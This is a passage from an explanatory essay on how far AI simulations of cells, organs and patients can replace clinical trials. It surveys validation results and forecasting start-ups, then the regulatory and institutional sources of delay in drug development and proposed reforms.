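A simulator that predicts the effects of existing drugs well might still fail on new kinds. Approved drugs act on only around 700 of the roughly 20,000 kinds of protein that human genes encode. Testing a simulator on fifty drugs that lower cholesterol in the same way is closer to running one test than fifty. A tougher test would be to build the simulator without data from any drug that has a certain mechanism, then check how well it predicts the effects of those drugs. Repeating this for hundreds of mechanisms would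 give a fair idea of how often the simulator fails on new ones. But people chose all those mechanisms because they seemed promising enough to try, and a superintelligence might choose very different ones, for which the failure rate could differ.

A test of such a simulator should include cases like TGN1412, the antibody that almost killed six volunteers. A simulator trained on the monkey studies and the usual blood test would probably have predicted that the drug was safe. One that accounted for the absence of CD28 on the monkeys' cells might have predicted the danger. A drug simulator could give confidence scores for its predictions, as AlphaFold does for each part of a structure, but regulators would also have to check whether those scores were reliable for unfamiliar drugs.

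Simulation has already replaced full-scale testing of nuclear weapons in the United States, which has not exploded one since 1992. Its weapons laboratories now rely on computer models and smaller experiments. They could check the models against data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and they mostly maintain designs close to ones they have tested. Similarly, simulation could replace a trial much sooner for a slightly improved version of a familiar drug than for a drug with a new mechanism.

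For a drug with a new mechanism, researchers could test the simulator in stages. It would predict how much of the drug reaches the lungs on the first day, how strongly the drug blocks its target in the first week, and how the scar tissue changes in the first three months. Doctors would then measure all three in a small group of patients. If every prediction was right, regulators would have better grounds for trusting the five-year forecast, and patients with a fatal disease might reasonably take the drug before the five years were up. But the early measurements might not reveal an error about something that happens only in the fourth year, such as slow liver damage.

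## How accurate simulated cells, organs and patients are now

Scientists can already simulate single cells, some organs and groups of patients, and they have checked many of these simulations against experiments. Accuracy depends less on the size of what is simulated than one might expect. In 2008, a simulation of blood sugar in whole patients was accurate enough to replace some animal tests, but today's models of a single cancer cell still can't reliably predict the effects of reducing one gene's activity.

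### A complete bacterium

In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) present one of the most complete simulations of a living cell, a laboratory-made bacterium called JCVI-syn3A with only about 500 genes. Their mechanistic model follows the cell in three dimensions as it processes nutrients, copies its DNA, grows and divides.

A real syn3A bacterium grows and divides in about 100 minutes. Simulating this takes four to six days, or 60 to 90 times as long. Running the simulation 50 times took 15,000 hours on graphics chips, according to the University of Illinois' *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. That is 300 chip-hours per cell cycle, even though the model averages the movements of molecules instead of following individual atoms.

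University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that the simulated cells' division time matched that of real cells to within two minutes on average. But this was not a blind prediction, because the team repeatedly compared the simulation with experiments and refined it. The newsletter Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* lists several gaps. The simulated cell makes too little protein because the model leaves out the clusters of ribosomes that read the same genetic message. Its chromosomes separate only because the team added a small force to pull them apart. The team also borrowed data from other bacteria, because nobody has measured everything in syn3A, even though it is one of the simplest cells there is.

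A human cell has about 50,000 times the volume of syn3A and takes about a day to divide. If the computing required grew in proportion to both volume and division time, simulating one division would take around 200 million chip-hours. Ten million chips could do that in a day if they could share the work perfectly. Finding the data would probably be harder, since a human cell has about 40 times as many genes.

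### Large models against simple sums

Most researchers who want a virtual human cell therefore use learned models. The largest are *foundation models*, which learn general patterns from millions of cells before researchers adapt them to a particular task. To test a learned model, researchers change the activity of a gene in real cells, measure how active thousands of other genes become, and compare the results with the model's predictions.

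*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately crude rules. In the first test, the models had to predict what happens when two genes become more active at once. Their training data included the effect of each gene on its own and the effects of 62 other pairs. The crude rule added the two separate effects, so if gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and gene B raises it by 1, the rule predicts a rise of 3.

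All seven models had substantially larger errors than a prediction made by adding the two genes' separate effects. A good model should have an advantage at predicting interactions, where changing two genes together has an effect that their separate effects wouldn't suggest, because the sum can't predict these. The researchers found about 5,000 interactions in the data, but no model was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change.

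In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was not changed in any of their training data. None consistently beat a rule that predicts the same average response for every gene. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on experiments that changed genes in a different type of cell. Training on data from huge collections of unaltered cells helped only a little.

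Other groups got similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. All three researchers work at Pfizer, which would benefit if those models worked. *Systema* tested three established methods on ten datasets and found that simple averages did about as well.

Defenders of the large models reply that these tests use the wrong measures. Changing one gene often clearly affects only a few dozen others, so a model can have a small average error by predicting almost no change. In several newer comparisons, foundation models do better on some measures, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, concludes that "the jury is still out".

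Models that score well on one measure can do poorly on another. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six prediction models and three simple baselines. For cells from donors absent from the training data, all nine methods predicted changes that had a correlation above 0.9 with the real ones, yet they correctly identified only about 17 of the 50 genes that changed most. For new chemical compounds, which matter more for drug development, two of the methods got the direction of change right for 81% of the affected genes but predicted changes less than a third of the real size. Such a model might show which processes a drug disturbs, but not whether the effect is large enough to help patients.

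### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation, runs a yearly contest that tests virtual cells on unpublished experiments. In 2025, over 300 teams submitted final predictions of how human stem cells respond when scientists turn down particular genes. The teams had already seen some examples from the same cells. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concluded that models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics". On one of the three measures, almost every model did worse than the baseline. The winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics, and reported that AI alone didn't reliably beat the statistics.

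A regression model first described in 1970 came 15th in a prediction contest, according to *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) by Turbine, the company that entered it. Entrants also found that exaggerating their predictions raised their score on one measure, a small example of Goodhart's law.

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task and a broader set of six measures. Teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines (families of cells grown in the laboratory), three for a public leaderboard and three for the final. They could see only undisturbed cells from those lines but could learn from any other data.

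On this scale, a model scores 0 if it predicts the same average response for every gene, and 1 if it does as well as repeating the real experiment.

| Entry | Cell lines | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same average response for every gene | Both sets | 0 |
| Median team | Leaderboard | 0.07 |
| Average of real responses in related cell lines | Leaderboard | 0.11 |
| Third place (Xaira Therapeutics) | Final | 0.33 |
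| Second place (FlowState) | Final | 0.33 |
| Winner (Illumina) | Final | 0.44 |
| Repeat of the real experiment | Both sets | 1 |

The best models of 2026 therefore clearly beat the simplest baseline, but the typical entry barely does. Even the winner is still less than halfway to replacing the experiment.

Even the best teams relied heavily on earlier experiments. For 298 of the 300 genes in the final, scientists had already published the effects of turning the gene down in two other human cell lines, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The leading teams started from such results and adjusted them to the new cells. Illumina (2026), which makes DNA sequencing machines, credits its win partly to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, cleaned up and combined 222 datasets,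 most of them available to others. Xaira used a foundation model trained on 37 million cells but corrected its output with real measurements.

David Burke, one of Arc's advisers, said that the models don't yet add much to what researchers would learn by looking up the same experiment in another cell line. The scores suggest that they add something, since a plain average of related cell lines scored 0.11. But Arc's own analysis supports his main point, because it shows that the models have learned what cells have in common much better than what makes them different. When scientists turn down the same gene in two cell lines, the real responses have a similarity of 0.55. In the predictions of the ten best models on the leaderboard, the similarity was 0.77 to 0.89.

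Those differences are often what a drug developer needs to know. A cancer drug has to kill tumour cells and spare healthy ones, so a model that predicts the same response in both would miss the best candidates. The winning model also predicted changes in about 500 genes on the leaderboard's cell lines, whereas a typical experiment changes 22 to 44. Models did worst on a brain cancer line in which turning down a gene affected far more genes than in the other two lines in the final.

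AI agents can already do much of the work of improving these models. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI agents worked on the challenge for 34 days while a researcher sent a few short messages a day. The agents ran 4,550 computer experiments for about $7,700, and their leaderboard score rose from 0.10 to 0.23. On the final cell lines they scored 0.22 and came 102nd out of 807 teams.

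Because the contest allowed only two official results a day, the agents built their own test from published experiments. At first its scores correlated only weakly with the official ones (0.24) and were too high for the first entries. As official results came in, the agents found out why the scores differed and corrected their test, and the correlation rose to 0.88. AI may be able to improve the predictive validity of other laboratory tests in the same way. But in this contest the answers already existed and came back quickly. If each official result had required a new trial in patients, collecting all 47 would have taken far longer than a month.

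### Heart cells

Simulations of the heart have done much better. Heart muscle cells beat because electrically charged atoms flow in and out through channels in the cell's surface. Some drugs block a potassium channel called hERG, which delays the cell's recovery after each beat and can cause a deadly rhythm disorder. The allergy drug terfenadine left the US market in the 1990s for this reason.

Elisa Passini and colleagues at Oxford (2017) ran an *in silico trial*, which tests drugs on simulated patients or, in this case, simulated cells. They created 1,213 versions of a human heart cell, varying the strength of the ion channels to reflect differences between real cells. They then calculated how each of 62 drugs would affect the heartbeat, using laboratory measurements of how strongly the drug blocks each channel. The simulation correctly classified 89% of the drugs as dangerous or safe,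 judged by reports from real patients. Similar tests using rabbits had reached about 75%.

Simulating the whole cell works better than measuring hERG alone. Verapamil, a common blood pressure drug, blocks hERG strongly but rarely causes this disorder, because it also blocks a calcium channel and the two effects roughly cancel out. A test that measured only hERG would reject a useful drug.

The Oxford team knew which drugs were dangerous, so it could have chosen settings that happened to fit them. Li and colleagues, in an international project that the FDA helped to lead, guarded against this. They tuned a heart-cell model on 12 drugs, fixed the model and the standards it had to meet, and then tested it on 16 others. In 2019 they reported that it had met all the standards. Sixteen drugs is a small sample, but most simulations of the body still haven't been tested this way.

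Simulating a single cell isn't enough to predict every rhythm disorder. Flecainide probably killed patients in the CAST trial because electrical signals circled through damaged muscle, which requires many connected cells. To simulate this kind of circling, Arevalo and colleagues (2016) built heart models from scans of 41 patients with scarred hearts, then checked whether an extra beat would start a dangerous rhythm in each model. Patients whose models developed one were later about four times more at risk of a dangerous rhythm than the other patients. The exact figure is uncertain because the study had so few patients, and the models weren't used to predict how a new drug would change that risk.

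### Blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes can't make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An "artificial pancreas" measures their blood sugar every few minutes and uses an algorithm to decide how much insulin to pump in. A bad algorithm could give someone a fatal dose, so developers used to test new algorithms on animals first.

In January 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua in place of those animal tests. It contains 300 simulated patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Its equations describe how sugar from a meal enters the blood, how insulin spreads from under the skin, and how the liver and muscles respond. The scientists based them on detailed measurements of 204 healthy people after a meal, then adapted the model to people who make no insulin. In 2014, Visentin and colleagues compared an improved version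 with readings from 24 real patients after dinner and breakfast. On most measures, the average and spread of blood sugar were similar in the simulated and real patients.

The simulator let developers try an algorithm on 300 simulated patients in minutes, but they still had to test the best algorithms in people. The Virginia team's work led to a commercial system called Control-IQ, whose main trial followed 168 people for six months. The FDA authorised the system in December 2019, almost 12 years after accepting the simulator. Much of that time went on building better sensors and pumps.

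### Why these two worked

In both cases, scientists had understood the process for decades before they simulated it. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for electrical signals in nerves in 1952, and Denis Noble adapted them to the heart about ten years later. The simulators are also used for narrow questions. The heart simulator needs only measurements of how strongly a new drug blocks a few channels, which a laboratory can make in days. For diabetes, the treatment is always insulin, and only the dose and timing change.

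It also helped that scientists could compare a prediction with reality the same day, since a heartbeat takes about a second and a meal raises blood sugar for a few hours. The scarring in the lung example takes years to develop, and nobody has a complete list of the processes that drive it.

These simulators fail outside the narrow questions they were built to answer. Teplizumab, which the FDA approved in 2022, delays type 1 diabetes by making the immune cells that destroy insulin-producing cells in the pancreas less active. A simulator with equations for sugar and insulin but none for immune cells could not have predicted this, even if it accurately predicted how meals affect blood sugar.

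Researchers are now trying to use learned models to simulate organs they understand less well. *Digital twins of ex vivo human lungs* (2026) describes models of donated lungs kept working outside the body, where doctors can scan them, monitor their breathing and take samples. The aim is to judge how well a treatment works in each lung. A lung kept this way provides unusually rich data, but only for a matter of hours, and it isn't connected to a liver or an immune system.

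### Digital twins and smaller trials

A digital twin can be useful in a trial without simulating any organs. The company Unlearn makes twins that forecast how each patient in a new trial, including those who take the drug, would do on a placebo. The forecasts come from models trained on the records of patients from old trials. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency issued a favourable opinion on Unlearn's method, called PROCOVA, for Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials that measure an outcome on a continuous scale, such as lung capacity or memory.

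The method works by removing some of the variation between patients. If the twins' forecasts have a correlation of r with what happens to the real patients, then

patients needed = usual number × (1 − r²)

If the correlation between predicted and actual patient results is 0.3, a trial needs 9% fewer patients. Halving the number would take a correlation of about 0.71. Unlearn and the drug company AbbVie tried the method on data from a finished Alzheimer's trial. The correlations for different memory and thinking tests were between 0.30 and 0.39 after almost two years, so the trial could have enrolled 9 to 15% fewer people. If the whole reduction had come from the placebo group, that group could have been 17 to 26% smaller.

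In the trial of the weak lung drug, with 400 patients in each group, a correlation of 0.39 would cut the control group to about 295. At 40 patients a month, recruitment would take a little over 17 months instead of 20. Treatment would still last a year, so the trial would shrink from 32 months to about 29. That saving is modest but worthwhile, and a larger share of patients would get the drug instead of the placebo.

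It is also very safe. Because the trial still has a randomised control group, a poor twin reduces the saving but doesn't bias the result. Suppose the twins forecast that every patient will lose 200 millilitres of lung capacity in a year, but untreated patients actually lose 250 and treated patients lose 200. The forecast understates untreated loss by the same amount in both groups, so comparing them still gives the correct benefit of 50 millilitres.

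Without the control group, researchers would have to compare the treated patients with the twins directly. Both would show a loss of 200 millilitres, and the drug would seem useless. If the twins instead predicted too large a loss, a useless drug would seem to work. Twins can therefore replace the control group completely only if their predictions are right on average for patients treated today, whose ordinary care may be better than it was in the old trials used to train the twins.

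### Forecasting the results of trials

Some companies now claim to simulate whole trials. Beasley (2026), in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, a Reuters report from October, describes forecasts by BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen. The company gave Reuters its forecasts in July, before the results were known, and by October it had been right about five out of six:

| Treatment | Forecast | Result |
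|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a muscle disease (Novartis) | No significant benefit | Failed |
| Melanoma vaccine (Moderna and Merck) | Success | Succeeded |
| Wainua, for heart disease (AstraZeneca and Ionis) | Weak benefit | Weak benefit |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease (Novo Nordisk) | Failure | Failed |
| Pneumococcal vaccine (Vaxcyte) | Success | Succeeded |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease (Novartis) | Success | Failed |

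Novartis' chief executive had predicted that del-desiran would reach peak sales of $5 billion a year. The company's shares fell 11% when the drug's trial failed.

Always predicting failure would have got three of the six right, or four if the weak benefit counts as a failure. BioinvestGPT did better, but six is a very small sample. Tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, and the company's true success rate could be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. If that rate is five in six, it would need about 17 forecasts to have a good chance of ruling out coin-tossing.

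The comparison also depends on the stage of testing. At Norstella's success rates, always predicting failure would be right for 93% of drugs entering Phase 1 but only 45% of those entering Phase 3. High accuracy on early-stage drugs can therefore be worthless. Correct forecasts of success are more informative, because always predicting failure never identifies a drug worth developing. BioinvestGPT correctly forecast two successes. But the melanoma vaccine had already done well in a Phase 2 trial, and Vaxcyte's vaccine had produced strong immune responses, so a well-informed person might have predicted both.

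BioinvestGPT also made forecasts for trials due to report results before the end of 2026. It predicts that Biogen's lupus drug litifilimab will fail in two Phase 3 trials and that Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib will fail in Phase 2 trials for two bowel diseases. Since all of these are forecasts of failure, a pessimist who always predicted failure would do equally well. Biogen's Diana Gallagher warned that algorithms that learn from past trials may lean towards predicting failure in lupus, where regulators have approved only two biologic drugs. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, has "immense confidence" in how zasocitinib works and doubts that AI is close to making definitive predictions.

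### A correct forecast doesn't require a simulated body

BioinvestGPT says its system uses DNA data to simulate people who would qualify for the trial, then gives them a model of the drug. That may be how it works, but correct forecasts can't confirm it, because people can forecast trials without simulating anyone. In 2019, Lo, Siah and Wong trained a model on facts such as the results of earlier trials, how fast patients enrolled and the drug developer's track record. Given one drug that had won approval after Phase 3 and another that had not, the model rated the approved drug higher about 81% of the time. It included no biology at the level of cells or organs.

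Large virtual-cell models looked impressive until someone compared them with simple sums, and simulated patients call for the same caution. A fair test would give an ordinary language model the same published information about each drug as the simulator and ask it for a forecast. If it did as well as the simulator, simulating the patients would have added nothing to the forecast.

Asking for more detailed predictions would also help. A simulation of the lung drug should predict how much lung capacity the drug preserves after three months and after a year, which patients benefit most, and how many have liver problems. A guess that the drug will succeed could easily be right, but guesswork probably wouldn't get all of these details right.

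The failed forecast was for pelacarsen, a drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle in the blood that carries cholesterol. BioinvestGPT predicted that the drug would prevent heart attacks and strokes. After the trial failed, co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said "we got the mechanism wrong" and explained that the simulation had left out inherited differences in the particle's size. Nobody had thought to include that detail until the trial in patients revealed that something was missing. The explanation may be right, but it came after the result, and only new forecasts can show whether the corrected model is better.

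A reliable forecasting model could help companies drop weak drugs even if it doesn't capture how the body works. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of QuantHealth, another company that simulates trials, asks whether it will still be ethical in a few years to put patients into a trial that will most likely fail. But he says human trials will always be necessary.

### The "digital organism"

Eric Xing and his colleagues set out their plan for linked models of the body in *How to build an AI-driven digital organism* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026). They argue that living things are often too complex to manipulate, and too expensive and risky to experiment on. Axios reports that they compare the system to a flight simulator.

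The paper is a Perspective, so it presents a plan but no test results. The plan is to use models to filter out weak ideas before trials, not to replace the trials. That is a realistic aim given how accurate models are today.

Linking the models would compound their errors, because each would work from the output of the one before. If five models in a chain were each right 90% of the time, and any mistake spoiled the final answer, the chain would be right only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Researchers could limit this by feeding in real measurements between steps. Cell models are probably the least accurate at the moment, given the scores in the Virtual Cell Challenge.

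Xing told Axios that GenBio will soon release "the world's first implementation of the virtual cell". Several other groups would say they already have one. Arc plans to hold its challenge every year, so GenBio could enter the next one to show how its model compares with others.

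## How much of the delay comes from rules and institutions

Even a perfect forecast of a trial's result saves no time unless regulators let companies act on it. Much of the time a drug spends in human testing also goes to applications, contracts and recruitment. Human testing of the drug rentosertib, for example, will probably last eight or nine years. Its Phase 2a and Phase 3 trials need about 15 months of treatment in total, if Phase 3 patients take the drug for a year as in most earlier trials for the same disease.

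### Where the months go

Before applying to start a first human trial, companies can ask the FDA for an advice meeting. *Operation TrialBlazer*, a plan to speed up trials that the US health department (HHS) published in June 2026, reports an average of 380 days between that request and the application. The FDA then has 30 days to object. Ethics approval and contracts with hospitals can add up to 13 months before the first patient joins. In a slow case the total is about 26 months, and the FDA's 30-day review accounts for less than 4% of it.

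Companies spend some of the 380 days on necessary work, such as finishing animal tests and learning to manufacture the drug. But the prospect of FDA review also causes delay. Karim Mikhail, a senior FDA official, writes in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that companies routinely submit too much data because they fear that the FDA will put their trial on hold. For example, they might wait for long-term tests of whether a pill stays stable on the shelf, even though the first trial will last only a few weeks. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by providing only the manufacturing data that a first trial needs.

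Later trials have similar delays. Chew and Hauke report in *Beyond The IND Clock* that getting a hospital ready to enrol patients routinely takes more than 160 days, while the US National Cancer Institute's target is 90. The table combines these figures with others from earlier sections to give a rough calendar for a Phase 3 trial in which each patient takes a drug for a year. The fast column uses the 90-day target and the recruitment and review times of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine.

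| Step | Months at the usual pace | Months at the fast pace |
|---|---|---|
| Getting hospitals ready | 5.3 | 3 |
| Recruiting patients | 16.3 | 3 |
| Treating the last patient to join | 12 | 12 |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 49.8 | 18.6 |

The fast version is 2.7 times as quick, although patients take the drug for just as long. With three months of treatment it would be about four times as quick, but with five years only 1.5 times. Institutions therefore cause most of the delay for drugs that work quickly, while biology causes most of it for slow diseases.

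The fast column is optimistic for most drugs. Few trials attract volunteers as easily as Moderna's did, and a rare disease may not have enough patients to fill a trial in three months. The FDA's 18-day review was also for emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than full approval. The usual pace, however, leaves out the months companies spend analysing the data and writing the application.

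Powerful AI could do much of this office work. It could draft an application overnight, or read one for the FDA and point out errors. Teslo accepts that AI can already help with drafting, choosing hospitals and matching patients to trials, but expects only small gains without regulatory reform. Even if an AI writes a contract in a minute, the hospital's lawyers still have to sign it, and a proposed trial may still have to wait for an ethics board that meets once a month.

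### What Amodei asks of regulators

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug usually takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that new drugs often don't work and often have serious safety problems. He expects AI to produce more drugs, with larger effects and fewer side effects, and warns that these drugs will "simply jam or overload this system" unless regulators reform it.

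His main request is that the FDA and its European counterpart, the EMA, consider setting standards now for accepting AI simulation and analysis. Companies could then use these methods as soon as they work. He lists six uses:

- modelling how a drug moves through the body and what it does there
- predicting toxicity, so that companies don't have to test drugs on several animal species
- choosing doses more accurately, so that trials can test fewer of them
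- validating biomarkers in large datasets
- creating synthetic control groups, so that companies need to recruit fewer patients
- developing surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and diseases that destroy nerve cells

None of these would replace an entire trial. Amodei says regulators should adopt the methods "once they work", which is his only condition. He doesn't say how accurate a simulation should be or when he expects it to be good enough.

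Better dose selection could help a trial like rentosertib's Phase 2a, which had four groups of about 18 patients. If a model had reliably identified the best schedule beforehand, the company could have compared two groups of about 35, with about 30% less random error. A synthetic control group would save more time. The trial of the weak lung drug could recruit 400 people instead of 800, in 10 months instead of 20, but it would lose randomisation's protection against a biased forecast.

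The history of bone density as a surrogate supports Amodei's request to begin early. The FDA took seven years to accept it after researchers had analysed the data. If a good simulator faced a similar delay, companies would keep running unnecessary tests for seven years. Regulators could already specify the test a simulator must pass, such as predicting the results of a certain number of unpublished trials, even though they can't yet know how it will work.

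Amodei also wants regulators to consider "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval". He predicts that AI will soon produce many treatments that work very well "out of the blue", and he doesn't want regulators to be excessively sceptical of them. But regulators would still need some evidence from patients to recognise such a treatment. For a drug like AZT, a small trial with a short follow-up could provide that evidence.

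### Faster first trials

Amodei hopes to make some experiments unnecessary, but Teslo wants researchers to run more of the small early trials that she thinks AI must learn from, and to run them sooner. She recommends Australia's system for starting these trials.

In Australia, a company takes its plans for an early trial to a hospital or university ethics committee whose members include doctors and toxicologists. If the committee approves, the company notifies the national regulator and can begin. The regulator doesn't repeat the scientific review, but it can inspect the trial and stop it if it is unsafe. According to informal interviews that Teslo cites, trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States, where both an ethics board and the FDA review the plans first.

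She proposes a similar system for most first trials of ordinary small-molecule drugs. Accredited ethics boards with more scientific expertise would review the plans, and the FDA would still step in for riskier treatments such as new gene therapies. Removing the FDA's 30-day review wouldn't save much time by itself. The larger saving would probably come from the months companies now spend making sure the FDA won't object.

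China's regulator takes longer than the FDA to review an application and has up to 60 working days to object. Yet Mikhail writes that Phase 1 trials take nine months in China and may take up to two years in the United States. He is comparing a slow American trial with what seems to be a typical Chinese one, so the real gap is probably smaller. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) gives 220 days in China and 380 in the United States. Chew and Hauke conclude that Australia and China are faster because the whole system helps trials progress quickly after approval. China, for instance, makes companies commit to starting within 12 weeks.

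A second review doesn't always make a trial safer. Britain's drug regulator and an ethics committee had both approved the TGN1412 trial, in which six volunteers nearly died. But TGN1412 was the kind of drug that a notification scheme should exclude, because it acted on the immune system in a new way. Ethics boards would need enough expertise to recognise such drugs.

Faster starts matter most when researchers have to learn from one trial before designing the next. If each early trial takes a year to prepare and treats patients for three months, researchers can finish four in a row within five years. They can finish six if preparation takes six months, and 15 if it takes one month. AI could use the extra results to choose better drugs, so a reform that saves only a few months per trial might save years over a research programme.

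### Which evidence still has to come from patients

In the Petrie-Flom Center's August 2026 article, Epstein and Niazi propose a rule for deciding which trials to keep. They want the FDA to state which uncertainty each major piece of required evidence should resolve. They say the FDA should accept a validated model, laboratory data or a smaller study if it can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial in people when nothing else can.

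They also propose several safeguards. Companies should test their models against what happened to real patients, not only against other models. Reviewers should be able to see a model's training data, its assumptions and the ways it fails. The FDA should keep monitoring drugs after approval.

Amodei, Epstein and Niazi agree more than their tone suggests. All three want regulators to drop tests that a reliable model makes unnecessary, but not to accept a model before it works. They would probably disagree most about a drug with a new mechanism that an AI confidently predicts will work. Epstein and Niazi would still require a full trial, while Amodei would want a faster route. Developers of a superintelligence could also find it hard to meet the requirement to disclose how a model fails, because they may not understand how it reaches its predictions. Regulators would then have to rely on its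 record of correct predictions.

### What the FDA has changed

The FDA began to move away from animal testing before AI could replace it. In 2022 Congress removed the wording that had required animal tests since 1938 and allowed companies to use cell tests, organ chips or computer models instead. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out its requirement for animal tests of antibodies and some other drugs. The agency aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years.

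Dropping animal studies may spare a lot of animals without speeding up medicine much. Companies usually run the longest animal studies while early human trials are under way, so dropping them doesn't always speed up approval. Dropping a study saves more time when it would have delayed the first human trial or wrongly rejected a good drug.

In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance doesn't restrict which AI companies use to discover a molecule. For the uses it covers, the FDA asks a company to define the question, explain what the model will do, assess the risk, test the model and document the results. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a mistake could do.

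In one of the FDA's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for a day after taking it. The company now wants an AI to choose low-risk patients who can go home. The FDA rates this as high-risk because the decision would depend on the model alone and an error could kill someone. A simulation that replaced a Phase 3 trial would be high-risk for the same reasons, so the company would need very strong evidence that it works, whereas a model that only helped choose between two safe doses would need less evidence. Epstein and Niazi approve of this approach, which they describe as testing "whether the model is credible for the specific decision it supports", but want the FDA to work much faster.

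Most of the changes in 2026 deal with ordinary delays. In April the FDA announced two trials, with AstraZeneca and Amgen, that send it results as they come in. Schell notes in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* that it is still unclear whether this will speed up development much. In September the FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their first human trial and the agency reviews each part of the application as it arrives. Chew and Hauke think the pilot focuses too much on the application, because most of the avoidable delay comes from doing steps one after another. If a company arranged ethics approval and contracts while it prepared the application, it could save up to 13 months.

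HHS also plans to simplify ethics review for trials at several hospitals and to make it easier to run randomised trials as part of ordinary care, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026). Britain's RECOVERY trial tested COVID-19 treatments as part of ordinary care. Hospital staff enrolled patients on a short form and recorded little beyond whether the patients survived. The first patient joined nine days after the researchers drafted the plan, and about three months later the trial had shown that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives.

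The most ambitious measure is SURPASS, a five-year programme that HHS launched on 30 September. It will fund teams to test real drugs in trials without separate phases, analyse the data continuously and automate routine work. The teams will probably include companies that predict drug outcomes by computer. The aim is "a continuous learning system rather than a sequence of disconnected trials" (Jensen, 2026, *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials as Chinese competition*). Its manager, Daria Fedyukina, sees no reason why it can't halve the time or cut the cost to a tenth (Owens, 2026, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*). Halving the time looks realistic for treatments that work within a year or so, but not for those that need five years of follow-up.

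In *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026), Doctors for America, which represents doctors and medical trainees, objects that smaller trials and simulated controls could miss rare or delayed harms until many people have taken a drug. The group also complains that HHS hasn't said how it will validate the models, and fears that politics could decide when a model replaces human data. It is right about rare harms, which no change to a trial's paperwork can reveal. Publishing the validation criteria before the first trial would address much of the concerns about validation and politics, which is close to what Amodei asks for.

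### One trial or two

Companies normally need two large trials for approval. The FDA has issued draft guidance on when one good trial plus other supporting evidence is enough, according to Spencer Fane's *Operation TrailBlazer Launches to Restore U.S. Leadership to Clinical Trials*. Whether this is safe depends on what share of the drugs companies test work, and AI might change that share.

With the usual error limits, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to help in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance in two. A drug that works has an 80% chance of passing each trial. The share of useless drugs among those that pass is then:

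| Drugs tested that really work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

If AI raised the share of drugs that work from 10% to 90%, one trial would protect patients from useless drugs better than two do now. This is a good argument for Amodei's view that regulators' pessimism will become outdated. But regulators would need to know that the share had risen, and companies might submit weaker drugs if only one trial were required. One trial also gives less information about side effects than two. And since companies often run the two trials at the same time, dropping one may save more money than time.

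### Waiting for a dozen AI drugs

Hassabis expects regulators to get that reassurance once about a dozen AI drugs have passed ordinary trials. According to Hvylya, he thinks the drug-design system at Isomorphic Labs, the company he founded to develop medicines with AI, will be fully working in five to ten years.

Regulators could take a long time to approve a dozen AI-enabled drugs, since they had approved none by October 2026. If the 117 in that year's conference count succeeded at the industry's recent rate, about eight would win approval. At twice that rate about 16 would, but many are still in early trials, so the twelfth approval might not come until the mid-2030s. If regulators then took the further ten years that Hassabis has suggested, they would relax the rules in the mid-2040s. The human-level AI that he expects by around 2030 would then work for about 15 years under rules written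 for today's drugs.

Regulators could learn much sooner whether AI's predictions are reliable, because the predictions can also be tested on drugs that AI didn't design. Norstella's data cover about 1,100 drug programmes a year. If companies registered forecasts for a few hundred trials that are already running, many of the results would arrive within two or three years. This would mostly test forecasts about familiar kinds of drug, so companies would still need ordinary trials for new kinds. The FDA's plan for animal tests also shows that regulators don't always wait for a dozen successes.

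### Can institutions change quickly?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself. In medicine, their example, some people claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and his co-authors think the reply is correct, but that people should go on to ask how to make testing faster and what prevents companies from using simulations.

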